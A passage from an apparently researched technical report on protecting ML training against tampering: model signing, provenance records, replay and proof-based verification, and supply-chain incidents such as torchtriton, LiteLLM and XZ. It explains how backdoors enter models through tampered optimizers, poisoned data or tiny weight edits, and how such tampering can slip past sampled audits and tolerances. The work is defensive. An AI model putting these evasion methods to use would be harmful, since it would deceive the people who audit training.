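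The log is append-only, so people can add entries but not remove them. An optimizer's developers can watch the log for signatures they did not make. Users can check that they have the same version as everyone else, which makes it harder for an attacker to send a tampered copy to one laboratory. The idea comes from Certificate Transparency, a public record of website certificates created after the 2011 hack of DigiNotar, a company that issued them. Both systems aim to expose misconduct but cannot prevent it.

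Another problem is that people review source code, but pip usually installs a package that another machine built from it. Parts of that package, including the fused version of Adam, may be compiled, and few people could review compiled code by reading it. A provenance record helps by describing how the package was built. SLSA, a framework for securing software production, specifies such a record. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), it contains the identity of the build service, the build instructions and parameters, the environment variables and the hashes of the dependencies. The record uses a format from in-toto, a system in which each party in a chain signs a statement of the step it carried out.

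*Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that neither Sigstore nor SLSA records which registry delivered a package. If a developer uploads the same signed file to two registries, the signatures are identical. This hardly matters to someone who pins hashes, because an identical file is equally safe from either source, but it matters more to someone who checks only that a package has the right name and some valid signature.

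### The argument for signing models

Meiklejohn and colleagues want model publishers to adopt the same habits. They compare training a model to building software. The training code corresponds to the source code, the data to some of the dependencies, the training run to the build, and the model to the finished package. Attackers can strike at each stage. Researchers found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, and an attacker could have used them to upload malicious models under other people's names. Meiklejohn and colleagues propose that publishers sign every model they upload and that sites make signing the default.

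They also set out the opposing view, which is that the tools are still too unstable and any workable solution would cost too much. Their measurements answer the second objection. These are averages over five runs on a server with 128 virtual processors:

| Model | Size | Time to hash | Time to hash and sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2b | 14 GB | 0.88 s | 1.36 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30 GB | 1.05 s | 1.48 s |
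| Mixtral-8x22B | 262 GB | 157.3 s | 158.0 s |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 2,276 GB | 1,940.6 s | 1,941.2 s |

Signing adds about half a second whatever the model's size, and checking a signature takes about 6 milliseconds on top of the hashing. Hashing slows down sharply for models that do not fit in the server's 240 gigabytes of memory, because it has to wait for the disk. Even so, hashing a one-terabyte file took only 19% as long as saving it.

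Adoption is a bigger problem than cost. Hugging Face already let publishers sign their uploads, but Meiklejohn and colleagues cite research that found signatures on fewer than 2% of models. PyPI, the main public index for Python packages, dropped an older kind of signature in 2023 because few developers used it and many of the signatures could not be verified.

Newer signing tools have more support. In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) announced a tool from the Open Source Security Foundation that signs models of any format or size. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) also promotes model signing. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but a signature protects only the users who check it, and *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) notes that verification on download is still a manual step.

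### The torchtriton attack of December 2022

PyTorch offers stable releases and nightly builds with the latest changes. In December 2022, the nightly build for Linux depended on torchtriton, a package PyTorch hosted on its own index. An attacker uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI. Because pip gave PyPI precedence, it installed the attacker's version. Security researchers call this dependency confusion.

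According to PyTorch, the attack affected people who installed the nightly build with pip between December 25 and 30. The malicious program collected the user's login keys, environment variables and up to 1,000 files from the home directory, and sent them to the attacker through encrypted network queries. It ran only when a program imported the triton package, which PyTorch did not do by default. PyTorch's developers learned of the attack on December 30. They switched to a package with a new name and registered a harmless placeholder under that name on PyPI, so that nobody could repeat the attack.

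The program stole data and did not plant a backdoor in any model. But an attacker who can run code on a training machine could probably also edit the optimizer, so the incident is a fair test of the procedure. Anyone who had pinned the genuine torchtriton by hash would have been safe, because pip would have rejected the file from PyPI. Hashing only PyTorch's optimizer would not have helped, because the malicious code was in a different package and left the optimizer's file unchanged.

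Pinning is awkward for people who install nightly builds, though, because they want the newest code and would need new hashes every day. Anyone who made a new list of hashes during those five days from whatever pip downloaded would have recorded the malicious file's hash as trusted. Stable releases are easier to pin, but the people who used them were not affected.

### The ByteDance case of 2024

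ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024 and later sued for 8 million yuan in damages, about 1.1 million US dollars, as Mo and Goh (2024) reported for Reuters. The company said rumours that the case involved more than 8,000 graphics processors and millions of dollars in losses were "seriously exaggerated".

In an internal notice that November, ByteDance accused the intern of tampering with code to disrupt the training of models for a research project. *Ex-Intern Sued by ByteDance for USD1.1 Million...* (Xu, 2024) dates the alleged tampering to June and July. The intern repeatedly denied it and blamed another intern. The South China Morning Post reports that a Beijing court had accepted the case. The dismissal and the lawsuit are established, but no court ruling appears to be public, so the tampering remains ByteDance's accusation.

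None of these news reports mentions an optimizer. The claim about the optimizer comes from *Ethical Challenges Related to the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Award*, an unsigned report published online. It alleges that the intern edited PyTorch's source code on a shared cluster, changing the random seeds, data loading and the "optimizer's direction". It does not explain the last phrase, which may mean that updates moved the weights the wrong way. That would ruin a model without giving it a backdoor. The unsigned report describes five months of attacks, whereas ByteDance's notice covers two. Other evidence against the intern is also disputed. *Alleged damage of 10 million dollars*, published by it-daily, describes a recording that an anonymous GitHub page called a fake on the day it appeared.

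If the allegation about PyTorch is true, the case supports hashing the installed files again at the start of each job. The edits were allegedly made inside containers, where Git did not track them. pip's check would also have missed them, because they were made after installation. A fresh hash would have exposed the changed files at the next job, as long as the intern could not alter the reference hashes or the program that compared them. It would not have stopped some of the other alleged acts, such as shutting down colleagues' training jobs.

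### Systems that record hashes for training

*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) presents a training platform that produces a signed record for every model. A user uploads a dataset, a model and settings such as the number of epochs, but cannot run their own code. The platform trains the model inside a container with a fixed procedure. When training ends, it computes SHA-256 hashes of the dataset, the model and its performance figures, and puts them in a signed in-toto statement. It also signs a longer "AI bill of materials" that lists the inputs, the settings, the software environment and the results. Anyone with the platform's public key can check whether a file has changed since the record was signed.

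Producing the record took between 0.35 and 0.39 seconds on average, however long the training lasted. That was 2.9% of the total time for a job of 13.5 seconds and 0.17% for a job of almost four minutes. These were small jobs on a single computer with a consumer graphics card. A much larger model or dataset would take longer to hash, but training would usually take far longer too.

The platform is less useful as evidence about the optimizer because it records which container image the job used but doesn't separately hash the training code. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest adding hashes of that code, but for now a customer has to trust that the operator's optimizer is genuine. The ban on users' own code keeps out a tampered optimizer that a user might supply, but it also limits the platform to a few approved kinds of training in TensorFlow, another machine-learning library.

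*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) cites the ByteDance case as a reason to verify models and datasets regularly, ideally before every use. But hashing GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion weights, took up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor. Sentry instead hashes the model on the graphics processor, where the model has to be loaded anyway. It splits the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes many blocks at once, and then combines the hashes in pairs until one remains.

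Datasets need a different method, because training programs shuffle them. Sentry hashes each example separately and adds up the hashes. The total is the same in any order, so a shuffled dataset still matches its signature.

The fastest of Sentry's three designs hashed models 11 to 269 times as fast as the ordinary processor. With SHA-256, which modern processors have special instructions to compute, it was at most 30 times as fast. Sentry verified datasets up to 180 times as fast. In one test on images, verification took 13% of the time needed to load and prepare the data, compared with 41% on the ordinary processor.

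Part of this advantage probably comes from hashing many blocks at once, which doesn't require a graphics processor. Meiklejohn and colleagues hashed a 14-gigabyte model in under a second on ordinary processors by dividing up the work, although their server was larger.

The optimizer's code is small enough to hash without Sentry's speed. Sentry is useful here because it also makes it practical to verify the starting weights and the training data, either of which an attacker can use to plant a backdoor without changing the optimizer. The same method could probably cover the optimizer's saved state, but Gan and Ghodsi did not test that.

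### What supporters do not claim

Meiklejohn and colleagues call signing "a useful first step", but they say users can't learn from a signature alone what a model does or how its publisher made it. They also think technical measures may never fully prevent attacks on models, so their proposal aims to detect them.

Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge that a poisoned dataset in the correct format would pass their checks, and the platform would then sign an accurate record of a backdoored model. An attacker who broke out of the container could still corrupt the training, and one who stole the signing key could forge the record. Their security analysis also excludes backdoors in the platform itself.

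Gan and Ghodsi assume that the computers running the verification are secure, and they consider only tampering before a model or dataset reaches the graphics processor's memory. They suggest that secure hardware could relax the first assumption. One such approach is remote attestation, in which hardware signs a report of the software a machine has loaded.

Vandendriessche and colleagues see what they call "safe trainers" as the longer-term answer. These would be versions of the main machine-learning libraries that produce evidence of the training process itself, so that an outsider could confirm a model came from the training its developer describes.

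## The case for checking the training run instead of the code

People who rely on a model want to know that its weights came from a stated procedure applied to stated data. A hash of the optimizer's file is only indirect evidence of this, because it identifies a file that the training program was supposed to use. Supporters of checking the training run look for evidence about the computation itself. The trainer records the run, and a verifier recomputes all or part of it with code the verifier trusts. If the results differ from the record by more than rounding can explain, the run departed from the stated procedure.

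A verifier who replays the training run doesn't need to know where the malicious code was. An intruder might swap the optimizer's file after the hash check, attach a hook or tamper with another package. A hash of the optimizer's code would not have revealed the extension that Rahaman and colleagues built, but a replay without the extension would have given different weights.

Hashing and reviewing everything that could interfere with training is a much bigger job than checking one optimizer. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, measured a representative set of 48 open-source projects that cover an AI system from data collection to deployment. With their dependencies, the projects came to 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code. Only part of that code runs during training, but that part is still far more than a team could read.

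### A signed record that others can replay

*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (Berghoff, 2020), from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, proposed an early design that stores the record of a training run in a hash tree. The leaves hold pieces of data or their hashes, and each node above them holds a hash of its children, so the root depends on everything below it. To prove that a piece belongs to a binary tree with a million leaves, the trainer needs to supply only that piece and about 20 hashes.

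The leaves describe the network's design, the loss function, the optimization method, the settings and the random seeds. They also include a hash of every training example, the order of the examples in training, and the starting weights. The trainer signs the root, so any later change to the record can be detected.

For a complete check, the verifier confirms the signature, recomputes the tree, compares the data with its hashes and repeats the training from the beginning. The final weights must match exactly. This takes as much computation as the original run and requires access to all the data, so Berghoff also describes a partial check. The trainer saves checkpoints, each containing the weights and any optimizer state. The verifier picks some intervals between checkpoints and replays only those. The trainer must not know in advance which intervals the verifier will pick.

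For a network with 134 million weights, Berghoff estimates that each checkpoint needs at most 1 gigabyte including its hashes, or 2 gigabytes with optimizer state. The 2-gigabyte figure is right for SGD with momentum, but Adam's two running averages would bring it to about 3 gigabytes.

Replaying the training run exposes a hidden term directly. In the loan example, the record would show the unused weight growing by 0.01 at every step, whereas a replay with untampered SGD would leave it unchanged. Berghoff analysed the design on paper and reported no experiments.

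### How much a random sample catches

Suppose that an attacker tampered with $m$ of a run's $N$ steps, and that the verifier replays $k$ steps chosen at random. The chance of missing every tampered step is approximately

$$P_{\text{miss}} \approx \left(1 - \frac{m}{N}\right)^k$$

For a run of 100,000 steps, of which the verifier replays 1,000, this gives:

| Tampered steps | Chance of missing them all |
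|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% |
| 10 | 90.5% |
| 100 | 36.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% |

A verifier who replays 1% of the run will therefore almost certainly catch an attacker who tampers with 1% of the steps, but has only a 1% chance of catching one who tampers with a single step. To raise that chance to 95%, the verifier would have to replay 95,000 steps.

A tampered optimizer can fall in any row of the table. The first replayed step will expose one that adds a hidden term at every step, but random replay will probably miss one that overwrites some weights once. The verifier could make a point of replaying the last few steps, which are the obvious time for overwriting, but the unused weight in the loan example would keep a value written at any point in the run.

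A verifier could also catch large overwrites without replaying any training. With Adam's suggested settings, and ignoring weight decay, a weight can move by at most about 0.0032 in one step, or 0.32 in 100 steps. A verifier who has a checkpoint for every 100 steps could test every weight against that limit. To stay within the limit, an attacker would need more than 3,000 steps to move a weight by 10, and random replay would almost certainly catch tampering that lasted that long. The test would not catch a backdoor that needs only small changes to the weights.

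The arithmetic also assumes that the record gives the true number of steps. Berghoff points out that an attacker could declare an interval of ordinary length but run many more steps in it, with a large amount of poisoned data. The verifier discovers this only by replaying that interval. In Berghoff's example, the verifier checks 50 of a run's 2,500 intervals, and an attacker who falsifies 5 escapes detection about 90% of the time.

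### Proof-of-learning and the attacks on it

One response is to replay the intervals that look most suspicious. In proof-of-learning, a method from 2021, the trainer shares checkpoints and the verifier replays the intervals in which the weights changed most. This assumes that honest training tends to make small updates, as Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) explain in *Verde*.

An attacker who knows the rule can keep each change small. Researchers demonstrated practical attacks on proof-of-learning in 2023, and Arun and colleagues conclude that such methods may suit only low-value tasks. Seddik, Souihi and colleagues add in *Pots* (2025) that looking for large changes does not work well against backdoors, which often need only small ones. Berghoff had already noted in 2020 that an attacker could falsify neighbouring checkpoints to smooth out a sudden jump.

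A tampered optimizer could exploit the same weakness. A small overwrite at one step would not stand out, so the verifier would probably not replay that interval. A small term added at every step would be in any interval the verifier replayed, but it might pass as rounding error because proof-of-learning accepts results that are only close to the record.

### Checking each step, but only in the last layers

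Seddik and colleagues propose a method, Proof-of-Training-Steps, in which each check takes little enough compute that an auditor can check every training step instead of a sample. After each step, the trainer gives the auditor the new weights and the recipe for the step, including the data batch, the optimizer and the random seeds. The auditor starts from the previous weights, freezes the early layers and recomputes the update for the last layers only. If the result differs from the trainer's weights for those layers by more than a threshold taken from honest runs, the auditor rejects the step.

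Freezing the early layers works for a single step because the gradient of the last layers does not depend on whether the early layers are then updated. It saves time because the backward pass can stop before reaching them. On one model, checking a step was three times as fast as training it. Over several steps, the frozen layers fall out of date and the method becomes less accurate.

The tests covered the fine-tuning of four language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. When 10% of a batch was poisoned, checking only the final layer revealed a clear shift in three of them. In the fourth, Llama-3.2-1B, the shift appeared only when 50% was poisoned, even though this model learned the backdoor most easily. With 10% of the batch poisoned, it refused 56% of the requests that contained the trigger. Checking a few more layers improved detection considerably.

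Poisoned data affects the gradients of every layer, so the last few layers are a reasonable place to look for it. But a tampered optimizer can change any of the weights. If it added its hidden term only to the early layers, the attack would pass every check, because the auditor would never compare those weights and would start each new check from the trainer's altered copy. Seddik and colleagues tested poisoned batches and concealed training steps, but not a tampered optimizer.

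### Dividing the run into blocks

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, which covers every layer and works on larger models. It is for customers who pay a cloud provider to fine-tune a model whose weights they cannot see. The provider divides the run into blocks, each covering a few layers for a few steps. It stores the values that pass between blocks, along with the weights and optimizer state at the start and end of each block, and sends the customer hashes of this data.

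After training, the customer chooses blocks to check. A part of the provider's processor that the provider cannot interfere with loads the stored values and compares them with the hashes. It then recomputes the forward pass, the backward pass and the optimizer step, and compares the results with the record. Neighbouring blocks share their boundary values, so the checks form a chain back to the original model and the customer's data.

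With blocks of four layers and eight steps, Jin and colleagues measured these costs for 2,048 training examples:

| Model and optimizer | Slower training | Stored data | Time to check one block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, SGD | 17% | 206 GB | 78 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SGD | 21% | 146 GB | 48 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AdamW | 33% | 207 GB | 83 s |

AdamW is a common variant of Adam. At the rate in the last row, a million examples would need about 100 terabytes of storage. Checking is slow too. The run in the second row took 76 seconds and had well over 100 blocks, so checking all of them would take more than an hour and a half of processor time, though several machines could share the work.

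Most customers would check only a sample of the blocks, which could again miss the tampering. Jin and colleagues calculate that if an attacker changes a tenth of the weights at a single step, checking half of the blocks gives only a 50% chance of detection. A tampered optimizer that acted throughout the run would be much easier to find. On the Llama model, a hidden term in one group of layers would affect 16 blocks, and checking 20% of all blocks would include at least one of them about 97% of the time. To be detected, the change in that block would still have to be larger than the rounding error the check allows.

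### Hiring several trainers

Verde, the system that Arun and colleagues designed, catches even a single tampered step without a sample. A client gives the same job to two or more providers and compares hashes of their results. If the hashes differ, a referee finds out who is wrong in three stages:

1. The providers send hashes of their checkpoints. The referee finds the first disagreement, and the providers rerun that part of training with more frequent checkpoints until only one step remains.
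2. Within that step, the providers send hashes for each operation in the forward pass, the backward pass and the optimizer update. The referee finds the first operation on which they disagree.
3. The referee recomputes that operation and rejects the provider whose answer is wrong.

If one provider used a tampered Adam, the dispute process would identify the first weight update that contained a hidden term. The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing power the model requires. With 20 checkpoints per round, the providers rerun less than 6% of the training.

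The client gets the correct result as long as at least one provider is honest. The client pays for the job at least twice, and every provider must produce bit-identical results, which slows training. Arun and colleagues still expect the total cost to be less than ten times that of ordinary training. A cryptographic proof would cost at least 10,000 times as much as the computation it verifies.

However, Verde raises no dispute when the providers' results agree. If they had all installed the same tampered package, their results would match and the client would accept a backdoored model. Hiring separate companies does not solve this unless they also obtain their software separately.

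### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a trainer show that a computation was correct without revealing the weights or the data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a 2026 survey, describes proofs of training as aiming to show that a model came from a specified training procedure, including its many optimization steps. The trainer must prove that each step followed the specified update rule, so a trainer who used a tampered optimizer could not produce a valid proof. Because the proof covers every step, an attacker cannot rely on tampered steps going unchecked, as they might if a verifier checked only a sample.

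Producing these proofs is very slow. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, a 2024 system, takes about 15 minutes per training step for VGG-11, a small image network. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps one after another would take nearly three years.

Proofs are faster for fine-tuning methods that freeze the original weights and train only small added matrices, called adapters. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports an average of 16.8 seconds per step for small adapters, so 10,000 steps would take about 47 hours. Checking the final proof on a laptop takes less than a fifth of a second. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) cites a system that needs about 250 seconds per step for a model with 13 billion weights.

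Liang and colleagues reduce the computation needed by proving a finished model's test score instead of its training. The trainer commits to the model, an auditor chooses the test text, and the trainer then proves the score. The parts of the computation they measured took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The proof leaves out the backward pass and the optimizer, so the length of the training run doesn't affect these times, and the name "proof of training" is misleading. A model with a backdoor could earn a good score and a valid proof unless the auditor's text happened to contain the trigger.

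Existing proof systems also convert the model to fixed-point arithmetic, so they prove a slightly different computation from the one the graphics processors performed. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a design that would check the actual arithmetic at sampled points of a very large run. Trainers would publish hashes of intermediate values during training, and an independent device would record traffic between machines so that trainers couldn't fabricate a run. The researchers estimate that this would add about 2% to 10% to the cost of training and that a working prototype is about three years away. They list 13 unsolved problems.

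### The objection that honest runs differ

Most of these methods compare a replay with a record, which assumes that two honest runs agree. Honest runs often differ because computers round the result of each floating-point operation, so the order of the operations matters. In 16-bit arithmetic, adding 65,504 and −65,504 and then 1 gives 1. Adding −65,504 and 1 first gives −65,503, which is rounded to −65,504 because the format cannot represent it, so the total is 0.

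Graphics processors add up thousands of products at a time, and different processor models do this in different ways. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) multiplied the same two lists of four numbers on two NVIDIA processors and got 0.0020 on the A100 and 0 on the L40S. Such differences grow over a training run because each step starts from the weights the previous one produced.

Cesarano and Monperrus argue that this rules out checking a trained model by recomputing its hash. If an attacker took over a training cluster and produced a backdoored model, an honest rerun elsewhere would give different weights, but so would a rerun of honest training, so the mismatch would not prove tampering. They recommend using hashes for the parts of the process that always give the same output, such as data preparation, and having the trainer's systems attest that training itself followed an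 approved procedure.

The objection holds for training with ordinary settings, but not in general. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) repeatedly got identical results from training runs on the same type of graphics processor, and the results differed only when they changed the type. Engineers can remove these differences, and several groups have measured the overhead of doing so.

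**Fixing the order of operations.** Arun and colleagues wrote replacements for common operations that add numbers in the same order on every processor. With them, training a language model with one billion weights took 67% longer on an A100 and 374% longer on the older T4. The software runs on only one processor at a time and supports only 32-bit arithmetic. Repeatability slows training less when everyone uses the same hardware. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report a slowdown of 1.6% to 8.2% for a seven-billion-weight model on eight H100 processors. However, one common way of dividing a large model among processors loses 64% to 89% of its communication bandwidth when the results must be repeatable.

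**Recording the rounding.** Srivastava and colleagues have the trainer compute in higher precision, round the results, and record the direction of rounding in doubtful cases. An auditor with different hardware uses this record to round the same way. The method removed every difference between the results from three types of processor, both for an image network with 23 million weights and for fine-tuning GPT-2. Arun and colleagues report that it adds 20% to 40% to training time and, for a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion weights, produces 18 megabytes of records per step, or 1.8 terabytes over 100,000 steps. They also object that the method fails when rounding errors exceed the extra precision, which can sometimes happen.

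**Imitating the hardware.** Badash and colleagues worked out how NVIDIA's matrix units round and add, and wrote software that does the same on an ordinary processor. The software reproduced the results of large matrix multiplications bit for bit, for three generations of hardware and three number formats. The trainer doesn't have to change anything, and the verifier only needs to know which graphics processor was used. The software covers only matrix multiplication, not the rest of a training step, and an ordinary processor is much slower, so the method is better suited to checking samples than whole runs.

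**Allowing a tolerance.** AFTUNE and Proof-of-Training-Steps accept small differences. This is the easiest method to adopt, but an attacker could make changes small enough to fall within the tolerance. Jin and colleagues found that in the 16-bit bfloat16 format, rounding errors in a running model's internal values were as large as some malicious changes. Using 32-bit numbers made the errors at least 1,000 times smaller and restored a safe margin between the two.

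Jin and colleagues found that even in bfloat16, the backdoors they tried needed changes to the weights several orders of magnitude larger than the rounding error. But they measured each change as a whole, and a tampered optimizer could divide the same change among hundreds of blocks. Each check starts from the recorded weights, so it would measure only a small part of the total change. They did not test such an attack.

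A change to very few weights is also hard to detect with a measure that averages over a layer. If a layer has 10 million weights of about 0.02 each, adding 0.01 to one of them changes the layer by only 0.016% in AFTUNE's relative measure.

### What happened when researchers rebuilt quantized models

A recent study of quantization, a simpler process than training, gives some idea of how hard exact replay is in practice. Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits so that the model can run on smaller machines. It takes one pass over the weights on an ordinary processor, whereas training takes many thousands of steps. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded model collections on Hugging Face that use GGUF, a popular format for quantized models.

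None of the 198 recorded the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings used to make the quantized files. A stranger could not confirm from these records that any of the files came from the original model.

Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight files from four of the better-documented collections. Using only the published information, they succeeded with one. After they supplied two missing settings, seven of the eight matched bit for bit on a standard x86 processor. One was the list of number formats for the different parts of the model, and the other was whether the compiler fuses a multiplication and the following addition into one operation, which rounds once instead of twice.

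The second setting explained most of the differences between machines. Two types of computer produced identical files for only one of four quantization formats with default settings, but for all four with fusing turned off. The change had almost no effect on the model's quality, with a perplexity of 10.750 instead of 10.744.

The study also measured how much tampering an attacker could hide if a verifier had to accept differences between honest versions. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, two honest versions differed in about 0.2% of the weights, mostly by very small amounts. A verifier who did not know which computer had made the file would have to accept a wider range. Within that range, an attacker could make about two million edits at random positions, each changing a weight by the smallest amount the format permits.

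Deliberately chosen weight edits can do harm, even though random ones may do little. Liu and Tsai edited the weights for a single word, keeping every edit below the detection threshold, and the model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The attack worked on two of three prompts, and none of their statistical tests detected it. If honest rebuilds are identical, comparing hashes of the weights would detect such an attack, because even a single edit changes the hash.

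These results weaken the claim that exact comparison is hopeless, since most of the mismatches came from unrecorded settings. However, training is harder to reproduce than quantization, and even with quantization, one file made with an older version of the software never matched. The results also give reason to be cautious about tolerances.

### Whose optimizer runs the replay

If the verifier replays the run with the same tampered optimizer, the replay reproduces the tampering and matches the record. This could easily happen by accident, because the trainer and the verifier may both install the same compromised package. The verifier therefore needs an independent implementation, preferably one that other people wrote from the published formula.

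For the optimizer alone, this is practical. Adam updates each weight separately, without the long sums that make matrix multiplication hard to reproduce. The usual standard for floating-point arithmetic fixes the result of each operation, but two implementations can still differ if they order the operations differently, or if one fuses multiplications with additions, as in the quantization study. The trainer and verifier have to agree on those details as well as on the formula.

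The check would also need only a small fraction of the compute used to replay the whole step, because a verifier with the recorded gradients could recompute just the update. Adam needs about a dozen operations per weight at each step, while the forward and backward passes need about six per weight for every token in the batch. No published system appears to offer this narrower check by itself.

Recomputing only the optimizer's step would catch a hidden term or an overwritten weight, but not Rahaman and colleagues' extension, which changes the gradients before the optimizer uses them. To catch that, the verifier must also recompute the gradients, using independent code for the model, the loss and the data loading. If the verifier loaded the custom model code in which Li and colleagues hid their attack, the recomputation would repeat the attack.

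Even a fully independent replay confirms only that the run followed its stated recipe, and a run whose recipe included poisoned data would still pass. The verifier's own optimizer also has to be untampered, so it needs the same review and hash check as the trainer's.

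## Whether the trusted copy of the code is itself honest

Malicious code that is already in the reference copy passes a hash check. Supporters of hashing propose reviewing the optimizer once and relying on that review afterwards, which works only if reviewers read the same code that users receive and recognise malicious code when they see it. In widely used software, attackers have given users code that differed from what reviewers read. Whether reviewers can recognise malicious code in an optimizer is largely untested.

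### The LiteLLM release of October 21, 2026

On October 21, 2026, the official release process of LiteLLM, the package for calling language models, published version 1.107.0 with malicious code inside. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, give LiteLLM's own account of how this happened:

1. In May, LiteLLM accidentally published the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. The company removed the file but forgot to revoke the key.
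2. On October 10, an attacker used the key to enter the tool. There they found an access token that gave them full control of LiteLLM's source code on GitHub. They then stole tokens from two engineers.
3. The attacker tried to make the release process fetch its source code from a repository of their own. Nobody approved the change, so they used the first token to switch off the approval rule.
4. Releases normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. That week, LiteLLM had relaxed the rule to get fixes out faster, and any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker started it with one engineer's token and approved it with another's.

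According to *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (Park, 2026), the official process then built, signed and published the attacker's code. PyPI lists a SHA-256 hash for every file it hosts, including the malicious files for this version, so anyone who compared a download with the official hash would have found a match.

Park lists two exposed groups. Some people installed LiteLLM from PyPI without specifying a version between 11:39 and 13:23 UTC. Others ran one of the project's Docker images, which package the program with everything it needs, between 11:46 and 14:20 UTC. The affected images were tagged `v1.107.0`, `latest`, `main-latest` and `main-stable`. Martin reported in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (2026) that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, but this figure includes automated copying and is not a count of infected machines.

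Users who had pinned an earlier version were unaffected. LiteLLM wrote in a statement that "all previous versions are safe" (quoted in Markovic 2026, *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year*). Singh also found that the previous version and two test releases of 1.107.0 were clean (2026, *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*).

As in the torchtriton attack, pinning would not have helped a team that updated its list of hashes while the malicious file was online. Despite its name, the `main-stable` tag gave no protection either, because the project moves it to a new image with each release.

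### How the March attack differed

On March 24, 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM straight to PyPI, bypassing the official release process, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). The company believes they got in through Trivy, a security scanner that its release process used.

| | March 24 | October 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious versions | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 1.107.0 |
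| Route to PyPI | Direct upload with stolen credentials | Official release process |
| Time on PyPI | About 40 minutes (LiteLLM) or 2 hours 32 minutes (PyPI) | 1 hour 44 minutes |
| Downloads | Over 119,000 | About 49,000 |
| Official public Docker images | Safe | Four tags affected |

The longer estimate for March is more plausible. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts LiteLLM's usual rate at about 1,700 installations a minute. If the malicious versions had been available for only 40 minutes, their 119,000 downloads would have averaged almost 3,000 a minute. Over two and a half hours, the average is about 780 a minute. PyPI concludes from this rate that 40% to 50% of installations did not pin a version.

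After March, LiteLLM moved its releases to a separate repository, began signing its Docker images and adopted Trusted Publishing, a PyPI system that replaces long-lived upload tokens with short-lived ones. Trusted Publishing also lets users detect a release that did not come through a project's usual process. This check would have exposed the March upload, but the October release would probably have passed because it came through the usual process.

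Both attacks stole login credentials and let the attackers run further code on infected machines. Nobody has reported that either altered a training run. But version 1.82.8 in March and the October release could have reached training jobs, because their malicious code ran whenever Python started, even in programs that did not use LiteLLM.

People noticed both attacks in less than an hour and a half. Stealing credentials involves sending data out, and the security company StepSecurity found that the March malware also kept launching copies of itself until small test machines ran out of processing power. A tampered optimizer would not have to contact anyone or slow the machine down, so it could go unnoticed for much longer.

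This matters for the dependency cooldown, one of PyPI's main recommendations. A team sets its installer to reject any package less than, say, three days old, which gives other people time to find malicious code. A three-day cooldown would have blocked both LiteLLM attacks, but it would not block a tampered optimizer that nobody discovers in that time.

### When the package differs from the reviewed source

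In February 2024, a maintainer using the name Jia Tan released a backdoored version of XZ Utils, a compression package that most Linux systems include. The hidden code let the attacker into computers through OpenSSH, a program for remote logins. It went unnoticed for almost five weeks.

The attacker split the backdoor into two parts. One was hidden code in the public repository, disguised as damaged test files. The other was a script that extracted this code and built it into the finished library. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) explains that the attacker put the script only in the source archives uploaded with the release, not in the repository. Linux distributions built their packages from those archives, which came with signature files.

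Andres Freund, a software developer, found the xz backdoor after noticing that remote logins were using too much processing power. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, wrote that part of it was "solely in the distributed tarballs", meaning the source archives. Reading all the code in the public repository would not have revealed that part.

*Not In My Git Yard* (2026) treats infected release packages as a separate route of attack, and contrasts XZ with a 2021 attack on the programming language PHP. The PHP attackers added their backdoor to the public source code, and it was found before any official release included it.

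The October attack on LiteLLM also relied on a difference between source and package. Singh compared the released source archive with the public repository and found one extra line in a settings file. The line made the build tool include a folder that was missing from the repository and contained the malicious code.

A check for such differences would have caught the attack, but someone would have had to judge which differences mattered. Four other files differed from the repository, and Singh found the same harmless edits in earlier, honest releases. The release's version label also pointed to the wrong place in the project's history. A team used to small mismatches might have ignored another one.

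Better build tools can remove some hiding places for backdoors. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) proposes running each phase of a build in isolation, with access only to the files that phase needs. It notes that compiling XZ should never have involved reading its test files, so this isolation would have kept the backdoor out of the library.

### Thompson's compiler attack

Comparing the source with the package is hard when the package contains compiled code, because a compiler translates source code into instructions that look nothing like it. The compiler itself can also be malicious. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described such an attack in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, a 1984 lecture:

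1. The attacker changes the compiler's source so that it recognises the Unix login program. When it compiles that program, it adds code that accepts a secret password.
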